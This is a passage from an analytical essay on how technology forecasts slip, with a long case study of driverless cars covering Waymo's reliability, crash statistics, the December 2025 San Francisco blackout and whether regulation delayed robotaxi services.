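In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) reviewed the list with a panel of eight experts. The panel judged that about 45% of the forecasts had come true, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016). For example, businesses widely adopted computers, but people did not learn to hibernate for months. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95% of the list to come true. If they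 had given each item a 90% chance, their average Brier score would be about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication to be right, but fewer than about half of those in every other field. Albright thinks this is because computing parts had been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Mullins's figures fit this explanation fairly well, since 49% of forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded, compared with 17% of those based on asking experts.

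Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in military technology. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including an adventure novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them. The average mark was 0.76 out of 1. Technologies for gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, while weapons, vehicles and protective systems averaged 0.65.

These marks are much higher than Mullins's, largely because the test was easier. A technology passed if, by 2020, anyone in any advanced country had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one experimentally, with no penalty for arriving early. By that standard, a forecast of driverless cars by 2020 came true, because Waymo was carrying passengers in Phoenix, but a forecast of an assembler would still fail.

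### Cultured meat

Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, is a closer match for driverless cars because most of the forecasts came from companies with a product to promote. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (Dullaghan, 2021) collected 273 predictions, 186 of them from a list in the magazine Mother Jones. Ninety predictions about cultured meat reaching the market had come due by January 2022. Ten were right, and the other 80 were all too optimistic.

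Even those ten make the forecasters look more accurate than they were. At least three gave only a minimum number of years until a product would arrive, so, like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, they couldn't be wrong if it arrived late. Another came from Eat Just in the week it made the first sale, in December 2020, when a private members' club in Singapore began serving the company's chicken nuggets. The nuggets were about 70% cultured meat, and the company sold them at a loss.

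Dullaghan quotes several of the failed predictions, which missed by very different amounts. I calculated the ratios below by treating the Singapore sale as the predicted event.

| Forecast | Years forecast | Years taken | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Kosnik, scientist, June 2006 | 5 | 14.5 | 2.9 |
| Jason Matheny, New Harvest (a research charity), August 2009 | 10 | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| Just (later Eat Just), February 2018 | 0.9 | 2.8 | About 3.2 |
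| Just, early 2019 | 0.9 | 1.8 | About 2.1 |

Matheny's forecast counts as one of the 80 failures, although it would easily pass Mullins's 30% rule. The company's own forecasts have high ratios even though they looked only one or two years ahead. Kosnik's forecast depended on funding, so a ratio of 2.9 may be a little unfair to him.

Dullaghan warns that the sample is neither systematic nor representative. The futurist Anders Sandberg, responding to the results, suspected that pessimists are missing from such collections because they think the technology is impossible or irrelevant, or are too unsure when it will arrive to give a date. This is very likely part of the explanation.

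People who know this record can also overcorrect, so distrusting company forecasts isn't enough to produce an accurate one. Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*, from 2022, cites the companies' optimism but is much more pessimistic. Two outside evaluators have since argued that it probably understates the technology's medium-term potential. According to *Rethinking the future of cultured meat*, their reasons include the small number of forecasters and a unit error that probably lowered the estimates. It will be years before anyone can tell whether the evaluators are right.

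### Flying cars and electric cars

Flying cars are decades late by some definitions and already exist by others. Mullins counts a forecast that they would exist by 2010 as fulfilled, because people had built some by then, but does not count a forecast that they would be commonplace. Brooks points out that the term's meaning has also changed. In 2018 it meant a vehicle that could both drive on roads and fly, but now it usually means an electric aircraft that takes off vertically and works as an air taxi.

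Air taxis are late too. In 2022 a market report predicted that they would bring in $1.5 billion in revenue worldwide in 2025, but the actual figure was zero. By then two of the best-known German companies, Volocopter and Lilium, had become insolvent. By the start of 2026 the American company Joby had flown a piloted aircraft between two places in Dubai, and its rival Archer was promising paid flights in Abu Dhabi later that year.

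Electric cars have worked for years, so forecasts about them concern only how fast people will buy them. In January 2018 Brooks predicted that battery-electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and enthusiasts called him a pessimist. The share was 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, which was unusually high because buyers were hurrying to use a tax credit that expired at the end of September. Brooks doubts that the share will reach 12% in 2027. His prediction looks correct as worded, but he says he was "way too optimistic", evidently because he had thought the share could reach 30% soon after 2027.

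In Norway, by contrast, electric cars made up 89% of sales in 2024, largely because of taxes on petrol cars. The technology was the same in both countries, so a forecaster could not have predicted the difference between their shares by learning more about batteries.

### Technologies that outran their forecasts

The rocket company SpaceX has done both better and worse than Brooks expected. It had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. Brooks had made no specific prediction about Falcon 9, but he admits he did not foresee anything like this many launches. His predictions for the company's next rocket, now called Starship, were more cautious than the chief executive's but still too optimistic, and Starship had not reached orbit by January 2026. The outcomes probably differed because Falcon 9 was already flying when Brooks wrote, while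 Starship was still in development. SpaceX also created much of the demand for Falcon 9, since about half the launches were its own, many of them carrying its internet satellites.

The record of launch forecasts up to then would have been a poor guide. New Space Economy's *FAA's Problem of Overestimated Launch Demand Forecasts* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches in the United States, overestimated demand for them between 1995 and 2017. The agency also has a duty to promote the industry, which may have made it optimistic but doesn't prove that it inflated its figures. A reader who had learned from this record to expect fewer launches than forecast would have been doing so just as Falcon 9 launches began to increase rapidly.

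Solar power beat official projections by even more. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, so the slippage ratio is about a third. The projection assumed that governments would not adopt new policies, so it was not quite a prediction, but many people used it as one, and it was wrong in the opposite direction from the car makers' forecasts. Solar panels fit Albright's description of a predictable technology well, because they had been getting cheaper for decades as manufacturers made more of them.

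### Ray Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil, who expected molecular factories in the 2020s, claims that 86% of his predictions have come true. He counts 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. A supporter cited Wikipedia's list of his predictions as evidence for the 86%. The programmer Dan Luu then graded that list and found that 7% were right.

A larger group of graders reached results closer to Luu's. Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI predictions, recruited volunteers to assess Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they judged 12% of the predictions true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide about the rest. Many of the failures concerned virtual reality, such as the prediction that a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch would be widely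 available. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had done considerably better.

Graders disagree partly because they divide up the text differently. If a paragraph makes three unrelated claims, each with a 60% chance of being right, someone who grades the claims separately will mark 60% of them right on average, but someone who requires all three to be right will have only a 22% chance of marking the paragraph right. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's report on an earlier round of grading, mentions this problem and adds that "X is Y" could mean that X is always Y, usually Y or Y at least once. A grader who misunderstands a vague prediction will also tend to mark it wrong, since most made-up statements about the future are false.

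These differences could easily double a score, but 86% is still not a reasonable summary. Kurzweil graded himself, and he had a motive to interpret each prediction generously and enough leeway to do so. The independent graders used different lists and methods, and still found most of the predictions false.

Luu's more useful criticism is that Kurzweil assumed exponential growth almost everywhere. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual increase in the United States at about 0.2 years per year. Albright recommends extending steady trends, but the forecaster first has to check that the trend exists, as it did for the cost of computing but not for life expectancy.

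### Choosing a reference class

"Promoted technologies" is too broad to be a good reference class. The evidence supports expecting a delay when the date comes from people promoting a product that nobody has yet sold, and the cultured-meat companies' forecasts were no better than the car makers'. Forecasts in research reports and government studies have a more mixed record. Roughly a third come close to the right date, and the rest are probably too early more often than too late, if events that never happened are counted. Forecasts of how widely a working product will spread as it gets cheaper can be much too low, as they were for solar power, but they can also be too high, as they were for American electric cars.

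Molecular manufacturing belongs in the first of these classes, and so did driverless cars until Waymo opened its service in Phoenix. But a typical member of that class was probably less late than these two, because their delays helped make them famous. Suppose that 60 of 100 technologies arrive late, and that people remember the forecasts for 40% of the late ones but only 10% of the others. A reader will then hear about 24 late technologies and four others, and conclude that 86% are late. Readers probably overestimate the length of the delays too, since a product that is twenty years late attracts more ridicule than one that is two years late. Solar power and Falcon 9 can't correct for this, because they are well known for growing unusually fast.

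Collections of forecasts also leave out technologies that the forecasters never thought of. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked at 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine Technology Review picked between 2001 and 2005. Seven were too vague to assess. Of the other 33, only four had markets worth more than $10 billion about a decade later, and 14 had markets worth less than $100 million, including nanowires and "nano solar cells". Funk then found eight technologies with markets worth more than $10 billion that the magazine had missed, led by smartphones at $400 billion. He chose these with hindsight, which is a little unfair to the editors, but an assessment of the magazine's list alone would have left them out.

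Medical experts had a much better record, but they also failed to predict some breakthroughs. In 2001 a panel predicted advances in Alzheimer's disease and heart disease over the next twenty years. In *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, Shekelle and Goldman (2018) report that a second panel, in 2017, judged 15 of the 17 predictions close to correct or at least right about the direction. The second panel also identified three breakthroughs that the first had not predicted. Such breakthroughs have no slippage ratio because nobody forecast a date for them, so even a complete list of old forecasts will make progress look slower than it was.

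## From a working demonstration to a dependable service

Driverless cars performed well in demonstrations years before anyone could hire one, so the companies that missed their target dates were right that the cars could drive. Engineers usually blame the delay on the reliability gap, the difference between a system that usually works in a demonstration and one that can be left to work alone. This gap is often called the last mile, but it was larger than that name suggests.

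### What a perfect test drive proves

Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, rode in one of Google's cars around Palo Alto in about 2014. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the drive was perfect and made him think the technology was "very close".

A single drive without a failure is weak evidence that a car is reliable. If a car fails at random and completes some distance without a failure, an observer can be 95% confident only that it averages fewer than about three failures over that distance. A flawless ten-mile ride is therefore consistent with a failure every four miles. Stanford's winning run across 132 miles of desert in 2005 ruled out only failure rates worse than about one in 44 miles, and even that overstates the evidence, because Stanford's car was the best of many that tried.

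A short drive also includes mostly common situations. Suppose a mattress falls off a truck in front of a car once every million miles. A ten-mile demonstration has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including this, but a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, will encounter it about four times a week. A million miles is more than 80 years of driving for the average American, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023), so every week the fleet has to handle several events that most drivers see once in their lives, if ever.

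### How errors compound

A trip consists of many steps, such as crossing junctions, changing lanes and passing parked vans. If each step succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance of getting through n steps without a failure is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
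| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A car that gets 99% of steps right will look competent to a passenger who watches ten of them, but it will complete only 37% of 100-step trips without a mistake. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that to 90%. A car can therefore improve steadily for years and still be useless as a taxi, then become nearly good enough fairly suddenly.

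The formula underestimates reliability if the car can recover from failures. A driver who misses a turn can take the next one, and a car that detects a problem can stop and request help. If a car handles 99% of steps correctly and detects nine in ten of its failures, and a person resolves those, only one step in 1,000 ends in an undetected failure, and 90% of 100-step trips have none. Remote assistance can therefore make up for much imperfect driving, as long as the car detects its failures and someone responds.

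### The march of nines

Karpathy calls closing the gap a "march of nines". Getting something to work 90% of the time is the first nine, 99% is the second, 99.9% is the third, and each takes about the same amount of work. If a service needs five nines, the job is only one-fifth done when a car completes nine trips in ten, though a forecaster who sees this might think it is 90% done.

The evidence for this rule is mostly Karpathy's own experience. He thinks Tesla went through two or three nines in his five years there but isn't sure which, and he doesn't say what the percentages measure. The number of nines depends heavily on what counts as a failure. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars in California stop for remote assistance about once every 200 miles, so they drive about 99.5% of miles without a stop, which is two nines. If only crashes that injure someone count as failures, Waymo's cars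 have six nines.

We can roughly check Karpathy's pace by treating an injury crash as the failure. A car that completes 90% of its ten-mile demonstrations fails about once every 100 miles. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, according to Waymo's safety data. Getting from one rate to the other takes 3.4 nines, or between six and nine years at Karpathy's pace. Counting from his ride in 2014 gives a date between 2020 and 2023, and Waymo opened its Phoenix service to everyone in 2020.

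The match is closer than the argument justifies, because the pace comes from a different company and a failed demonstration usually means a clumsy stop or someone grabbing the wheel, not an injury. Still, someone who had applied the rule in 2014 would have made a better forecast than most car makers did.

Each additional nine of reliability may take more work than the last, because rarer problems take more driving to find. To collect ten examples of a problem that occurs once every 10,000 miles, engineers must drive about 100,000 miles. For a problem ten times rarer, they must drive a million. Simulation can replace some of this driving, but only for problems that someone has thought to simulate.

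Reliability might still gain each further nine at regular intervals if the fleet grows fast enough. Waymo's total of miles with nobody at the wheel rose from one million in January 2023 to 271 million in June 2026, a tenfold increase about every 17 months. Google had no such growth in its early years, when it drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Karpathy also limits the rule to work in which failures have serious consequences, so he doesn't expect every demonstration to need a decade of further work.

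### How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

Even a car that has enough nines has to convince other people that it does. In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, worked out how much test driving this would take. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, began with the easiest case, a car that never has a fatal crash during the test:

C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

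Here R is the chance of completing a mile without a death, n is the number of miles and C is the confidence required. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so to match human drivers R must be 0.9999999891. For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(R) is about −0.0000000109. Dividing the first by the second gives an n of 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's total of 1.3 million miles was less than half a percent of it.

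If the cars do have fatal crashes, measuring the death rate takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% would require a test with about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The same 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive that far. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. By the same formula, the cars would have to drive only about four million miles without an injury to show that they match the human rate of reported injuries.

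Test driving therefore could not have established the cars' death rate before a public launch. That takes hundreds of millions of miles, which only a large commercial fleet can cover, and a company has to decide to launch before it has such a fleet. Waymo opened its service in Phoenix more than two years before it completed its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. The RAND calculation is a good argument for starting with a few cars in an easy place, but it can't explain why the first service opened in 2020 rather than 2017.

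### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and at its pace of about 50 million miles a quarter it will have passed 275 million in July. But the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, and people have died in crashes that involved Waymo's cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo turning into a car park, fell into the path of another car and died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August after another car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

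Waymo's software doesn't seem to have caused either death, but the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of who was at fault. For 95% confidence, the same method requires about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. The national death rate is also a crude comparison for a service that drives mostly on city streets. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

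DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that Waymo wants to go from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the present mileage per car, a fleet of that size would drive about 250 million miles every three months, so it would still take almost nine years to reach RAND's 8.8 billion.

The results on injuries are already clear. Waymo compares its crashes with those in police records from the same areas and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The rates below are per million miles, and the "serious injury" row includes deaths.

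| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Some of these results depend on Waymo's choices about how to count crashes. Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%, which is still large. The serious-injury figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo's count could also rise, because the company classes a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time.

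The comparison covers ordinary streets, with no freeways and little snow, and some of the human drivers were drunk or distracted. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a tougher standard. Waymo cites an insurance study that partly addresses this, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models over 25 million miles.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which isn't part of Waymo, did their own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The advantage varied a lot between cities. Waymo had only 35% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin,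 though the Austin sample was small.

Understanding AI's review of individual crash reports helps explain why the injury figures are so good. It covered 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and might have been partly to blame. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 miles an hour to six.

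Waymo's other apparent mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car onto a freeway that it wasn't cleared to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In Arizona a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Stopping is usually the safest response when the software can't interpret a situation, which makes it hard to train the software to handle the exceptions.

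### The people around the car

A car that stops because its software can't handle a situation needs someone to get it moving again. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The American staff include a team that handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. Brooks thinks that cars with this kind of help don't count as driverless.

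Some problems need a person on the spot. According to Brooks, the people Waymo pays to close car doors get the work through Honk, an app that tow-truck operators also use to find broken-down cars. Police officers and firefighters end up doing some of the work too, and by December 2025 Waymo had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, reports that Waymo and city officials agree that the company relies too much on emergency workers to move disabled cars.

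Waymo also needs detailed maps of the streets it serves and has to update them as roads change. Up-to-date information matters most around roadworks. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Finally, the cars need depots where staff can charge, clean and repair them, and driving there adds to their empty miles.

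A demonstration shows almost none of this, because the engineers running it charge the car, check the route and close the doors themselves. The march of nines doesn't cover this work either, yet a company has to redo at least part of it in each new city, however good its software has become.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. At some signals they also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer blocked traffic at junctions.

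The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, covered the city's hearing on what went wrong. Just over 800 Waymos entered the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m. and stopped 1,593 times, about twice each on average. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. City workers had to move many of the stalled cars. Waymo eventually suspended the service and sent its cars back to their depots in waves.

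The requests for help probably came in bursts or took much longer than a minute each to answer. Waymo describes a "concentrated spike", and the average workload doesn't look overwhelming. Over 11 hours, 7,000 signals come to about 640 an hour. If the cars had asked for help at every signal and each answer had taken a minute, 11 assistants could have kept up, and Waymo had about 70 on duty for its whole fleet two months later. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage knocked out mobile networks, which may have kept some cars from reaching anyone.

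Brooks blames a staff shortage, and he is probably right about the worst hours. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That distinction seems too sharp, since the software's routine requests for confirmation created the backlog.

Waymo's cars had asked for help at dark signals since the company's early days, and this had worked in smaller power cuts. Ten cars in the same blackout would have met about 90 dark signals between them, or eight an hour, and one assistant could have handled every request. More testing with ten cars would not have revealed the problem. The compounding formula would have missed it too, because it treats failures as independent, and one fire made hundreds of cars ask for help on the same evening. The event would barely change a year's average failure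 rate.

Waymo has since changed its system so that it can alert the whole fleet to an outage, and the cars then don't need to request help at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This deals with power cuts, but other events could stop many cars at once. Axios suggests that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block the emergency services after an earthquake. In April 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped across Wuhan, China, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

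### How long each stage took

The history of Google's project, which became Waymo, can be divided into stages of surprisingly similar length.

| Milestone | Date | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Google reveals cars that drive in traffic, with backup drivers | October 2010 | – |
| First ride on public roads with nobody but the passenger in the car (Austin) | October 2015 | 5 years |
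| Driverless service open to anyone (Phoenix) | October 2020 | 5 years |
| Tenth metropolitan area (invited riders) | February 2026 | 5 years 4 months |

The 2015 date is debatable because the trip, which carried a blind passenger named Steve Mahan, was closer to a demonstration than to a service. Waymo, the successor to Google's car project, began regular tests without a driver only in 2017, in the suburbs of Phoenix. Using 2017 would change the first two gaps to about seven years and about three years.

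Waymo spent most of the last stage on its first few cities. IIHS dates its arrival in San Francisco to 2022, in Los Angeles to 2023 and, on a small scale, in Austin to 2024. For more than two years after the Phoenix opening, Waymo's cars had driven less than a million miles in total with nobody at the wheel. The fleet now covers that distance in under two days. Waymo then expanded from six metropolitan areas to ten in one day in February 2026, and to 14 cities by September, as Compton reported. It evidently could reuse in later cities some of what it learned in the first few.

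Forecasters were least wrong about when the first service would open. In 2010, Thrun estimated that deployment was more than eight years away, which was a good estimate, since the Phoenix service opened ten years later. Google forecast in 2012 that the cars would be commercially available before 2017, which was nearly four years too early.

The forecasts also underestimated how long it would take to get from the first customers to driverless cars everywhere. Google expected commercial cars before 2017 and "ubiquitous" ones in 2019, which allowed only about two or three years. More than six years have already passed since the first customers, and Waymo has about 4,000 cars in a country with some 260 million. In 2018 Waymo forecast that it would have enough cars for a million rides a day, a target that is now four years overdue. Even Christiano's much more modest forecast, of driverless cars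 in ten cities, was two and a half years too early.

The forecasters seem to have assumed that the hard part would be over once the first public service opened. For Waymo, that was when rare situations, stalled cars and roadside work began to multiply. But we can't tell from the dates how much of the delay after 2020 these problems caused, because a company also needs permits and money to open in another city.

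## Whether regulation and money caused the delay

Companies and commentators often blame rules for the late arrival of driverless cars. Elon Musk regularly said his predicted dates depended on regulators' approval. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the industry that profits from crash injuries the biggest obstacle to wider use of the cars. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists technological, operational and regulatory challenges, which is probably right but doesn't help a forecaster decide how much time to allow for each. A technology can be very late without such rules, as molecular manufacturing was.

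### Permission and service, place by place

Laws on driverless cars differ between states and countries, which makes it possible to test whether regulation caused the delay. If the law was the main obstacle in a place, a service should open there soon after the law allows it. If years go by without one, something else was holding the companies back.

| Place | Driverless operation lawful | Driverless public service | Wait |
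|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | By 2017 | October 2020 | About 3 years |
| Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | September 2017 | February 2026, by invitation | 8.5 years |
| San Francisco | April 2018 for tests, August 2023 for Waymo's paid rides at all hours | June 2024 | 6 years from the first date, 10 months from the second |
| Shanghai | July 2024, in pilot areas | July 2024 or soon after | Little or none |
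| London | May 2026, with a permit | None yet | Over 6 months so far |
| New York | Not yet | None | – |

The longest wait was in Texas, where a 2017 state law expressly allows cars with no human driver. Even before that law, nothing stopped Google from sending a blind passenger through Austin alone in 2015. Yet Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) dates the first commercial rides in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio to 24 February 2026. Tesla, which has its headquarters in Texas, had the same freedom, so Musk's caveat about approval explains very little of his forecasting record.

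In Phoenix, Waymo spent much of the three-year wait testing cars without drivers. Arizona set no cap on driverless mileage, yet Waymo's stayed low for more than two years after the opening, so the law doesn't seem to have held the company back then either.

A long wait in Houston doesn't prove that the software was unready the whole time. Waymo could open only a few cities at a time, and Houston may have been far down its list, though that would still be a reason other than Texas law. The comparison also isn't a controlled experiment, since some states passed friendly laws to attract these companies. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) counts 18 bills on automated vehicles that 15 states enacted in 2018 alone. If anything, the motive behind the friendly laws strengthens the result, because service should have come soonest in the states trying to attract it.

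A company might also hold back where the law is permissive, for fear of lawsuits or of a crash that brings harsher rules. This fear was reasonable, since in March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee supposed to be monitoring it watched television on a phone. Investigators found that Uber's software wasn't designed to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. But a company that delays its launch because its cars might kill someone is worried mostly about the cars' safety, rather than the law. Rinehart thinks concerns about liability law in particular were overblown, because that law has worked well for new car technology before and companies have settled a string of cases since 2018.

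### California's two agencies

In California, a company needs permission from two agencies to run a paid driverless taxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may drive without a human, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Waymo had arrived in San Francisco by 2022, but the commission didn't let it charge for driverless rides at all hours across the city until August 2023. The second permit may have delayed Waymo by about a year. Waymo then took another ten months to open the service to everyone, which seems to have been largely its own choice.

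Regulation may also have delayed Waymo's service in San Diego. According to Hubbard, the commission approved Waymo's expansion there and in Sacramento in mid-August 2026, and Waymo began opening its San Diego service in September. The service was probably ready before the approval, since it began opening within weeks. But Waymo also opened in Tampa that month, where it didn't need California's approval, so San Diego may just have been next on its schedule.

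### How Cruise lost its permits

The best-known regulatory action against a robotaxi company followed a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and dragged her 20 feet (Fortune, 2026). California suspended Cruise's permits later that month. General Motors, which owned Cruise, halted the service everywhere and permanently closed it in December 2024, saying that expansion would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

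This looks much more like a safety failure that regulators caught than like regulatory friction. The human driver caused the first collision, but a software error caused the dragging, and every Cruise car ran the same software. A human driver who did this might lose their licence without anyone suspending other drivers, but any Cruise car could have made the same error. Brooks adds that Cruise was "not entirely forthcoming" about its safety problems, including this one. Regulators can't easily leave cars on the road if they don't trust the company's account of what the cars did.

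Waymo worked under the same two agencies in the same city as Cruise, kept its permits, and opened to everyone eight months after Cruise's suspension. California's regulators hadn't been especially hostile to Cruise, since they had expanded its permission to charge for rides only two months before the crash. Their suspension didn't apply in Texas or Arizona, so GM chose on its own to stop there.

The punishment may still have been too heavy. Cruise hadn't resumed driverless service in California when GM gave up 14 months later, and a clearer path to reinstatement might have kept a second large competitor in business. But it was also up to GM, not regulators, whether to keep paying for a service that was losing money.

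Waymo had a similar but much milder setback in November 2026. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101, and the next day one tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports similar incidents in May.

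Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too, where the DMV has no authority. It had already halted freeway driving for more than two months between May and the end of July. Waymo evidently agreed that the cars had a problem, so regulation alone doesn't explain the delay.

### Federal standards for the vehicle

American states decide who may drive, while the federal government sets standards for the vehicle. Most of those standards are written for vehicles with a human driver, according to the Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). A company that leaves out controls and equipment such as steering wheels, brake pedals and side mirrors therefore needs an exemption.

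Amazon's Zoox, whose vehicles have no driver controls, received an exemption on 30 July 2026. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) describes it as the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. It allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles over two years and to charge for rides once state and local authorities agree. More than half a million people had already ridden in Zoox's vehicles by that date, mostly or entirely for free, so the federal rules very likely delayed its paid service.

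They can't have delayed Waymo's in the same way, because Waymo put its equipment in ordinary cars that kept their steering wheels. GM had the same option when it promised driverless cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019. It would have needed an exemption for that design, but not to carry passengers in an ordinary car.

Tesla launched the Cybercab without waiting for an exemption, so the rule didn't delay the launch. Techdirt reported in September 2026 that the federal safety agency was investigating whether Tesla had broken the standards.

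The federal government has barely any rules on how driverless cars should behave in traffic. It was still drafting them in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Some companies would have welcomed one national standard instead of many state ones, but the lack of one didn't stop any company from launching in Phoenix.

### New York, where the answer is still no

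New York offers the strongest evidence that regulation caused the delay. Waymo got a permit to test in New York City with a driver behind the wheel. It drove thousands of miles, submitted ten reports and met the city's transportation department more than 20 times (Khalifeh 2026, *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*). In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless pilots elsewhere in the state, with a $1 million fee for each company, but she withdrew the plan in February.

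Jefferson (2026), in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*, attributes the reversal to labour unions, safety advocates and a drivers' group that Uber funds. Waymo's test permit has since expired, and no company may run a driverless service anywhere in New York State. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, concludes that the reason is political, not technical.

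That is mostly right, though nobody has shown that Waymo's cars could handle New York without a driver. The few thousand supervised miles they have driven there are far too few to tell, and the city has more snow and denser traffic than most places where Waymo operates. But Waymo served 15 American cities by mid-November, one more than in September, and had learned to start service in new ones quickly. It would probably have started in New York by now if that had been legal.

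A company can also face fewer legal requirements if it claims less automation. Tesla has put Cybercabs on New York's streets with steering wheels and people in the driver's seats. The city says Tesla needs no testing permit because it describes the system as level 2, while Waymo needed one because it described its system as level 4.

### Britain and China

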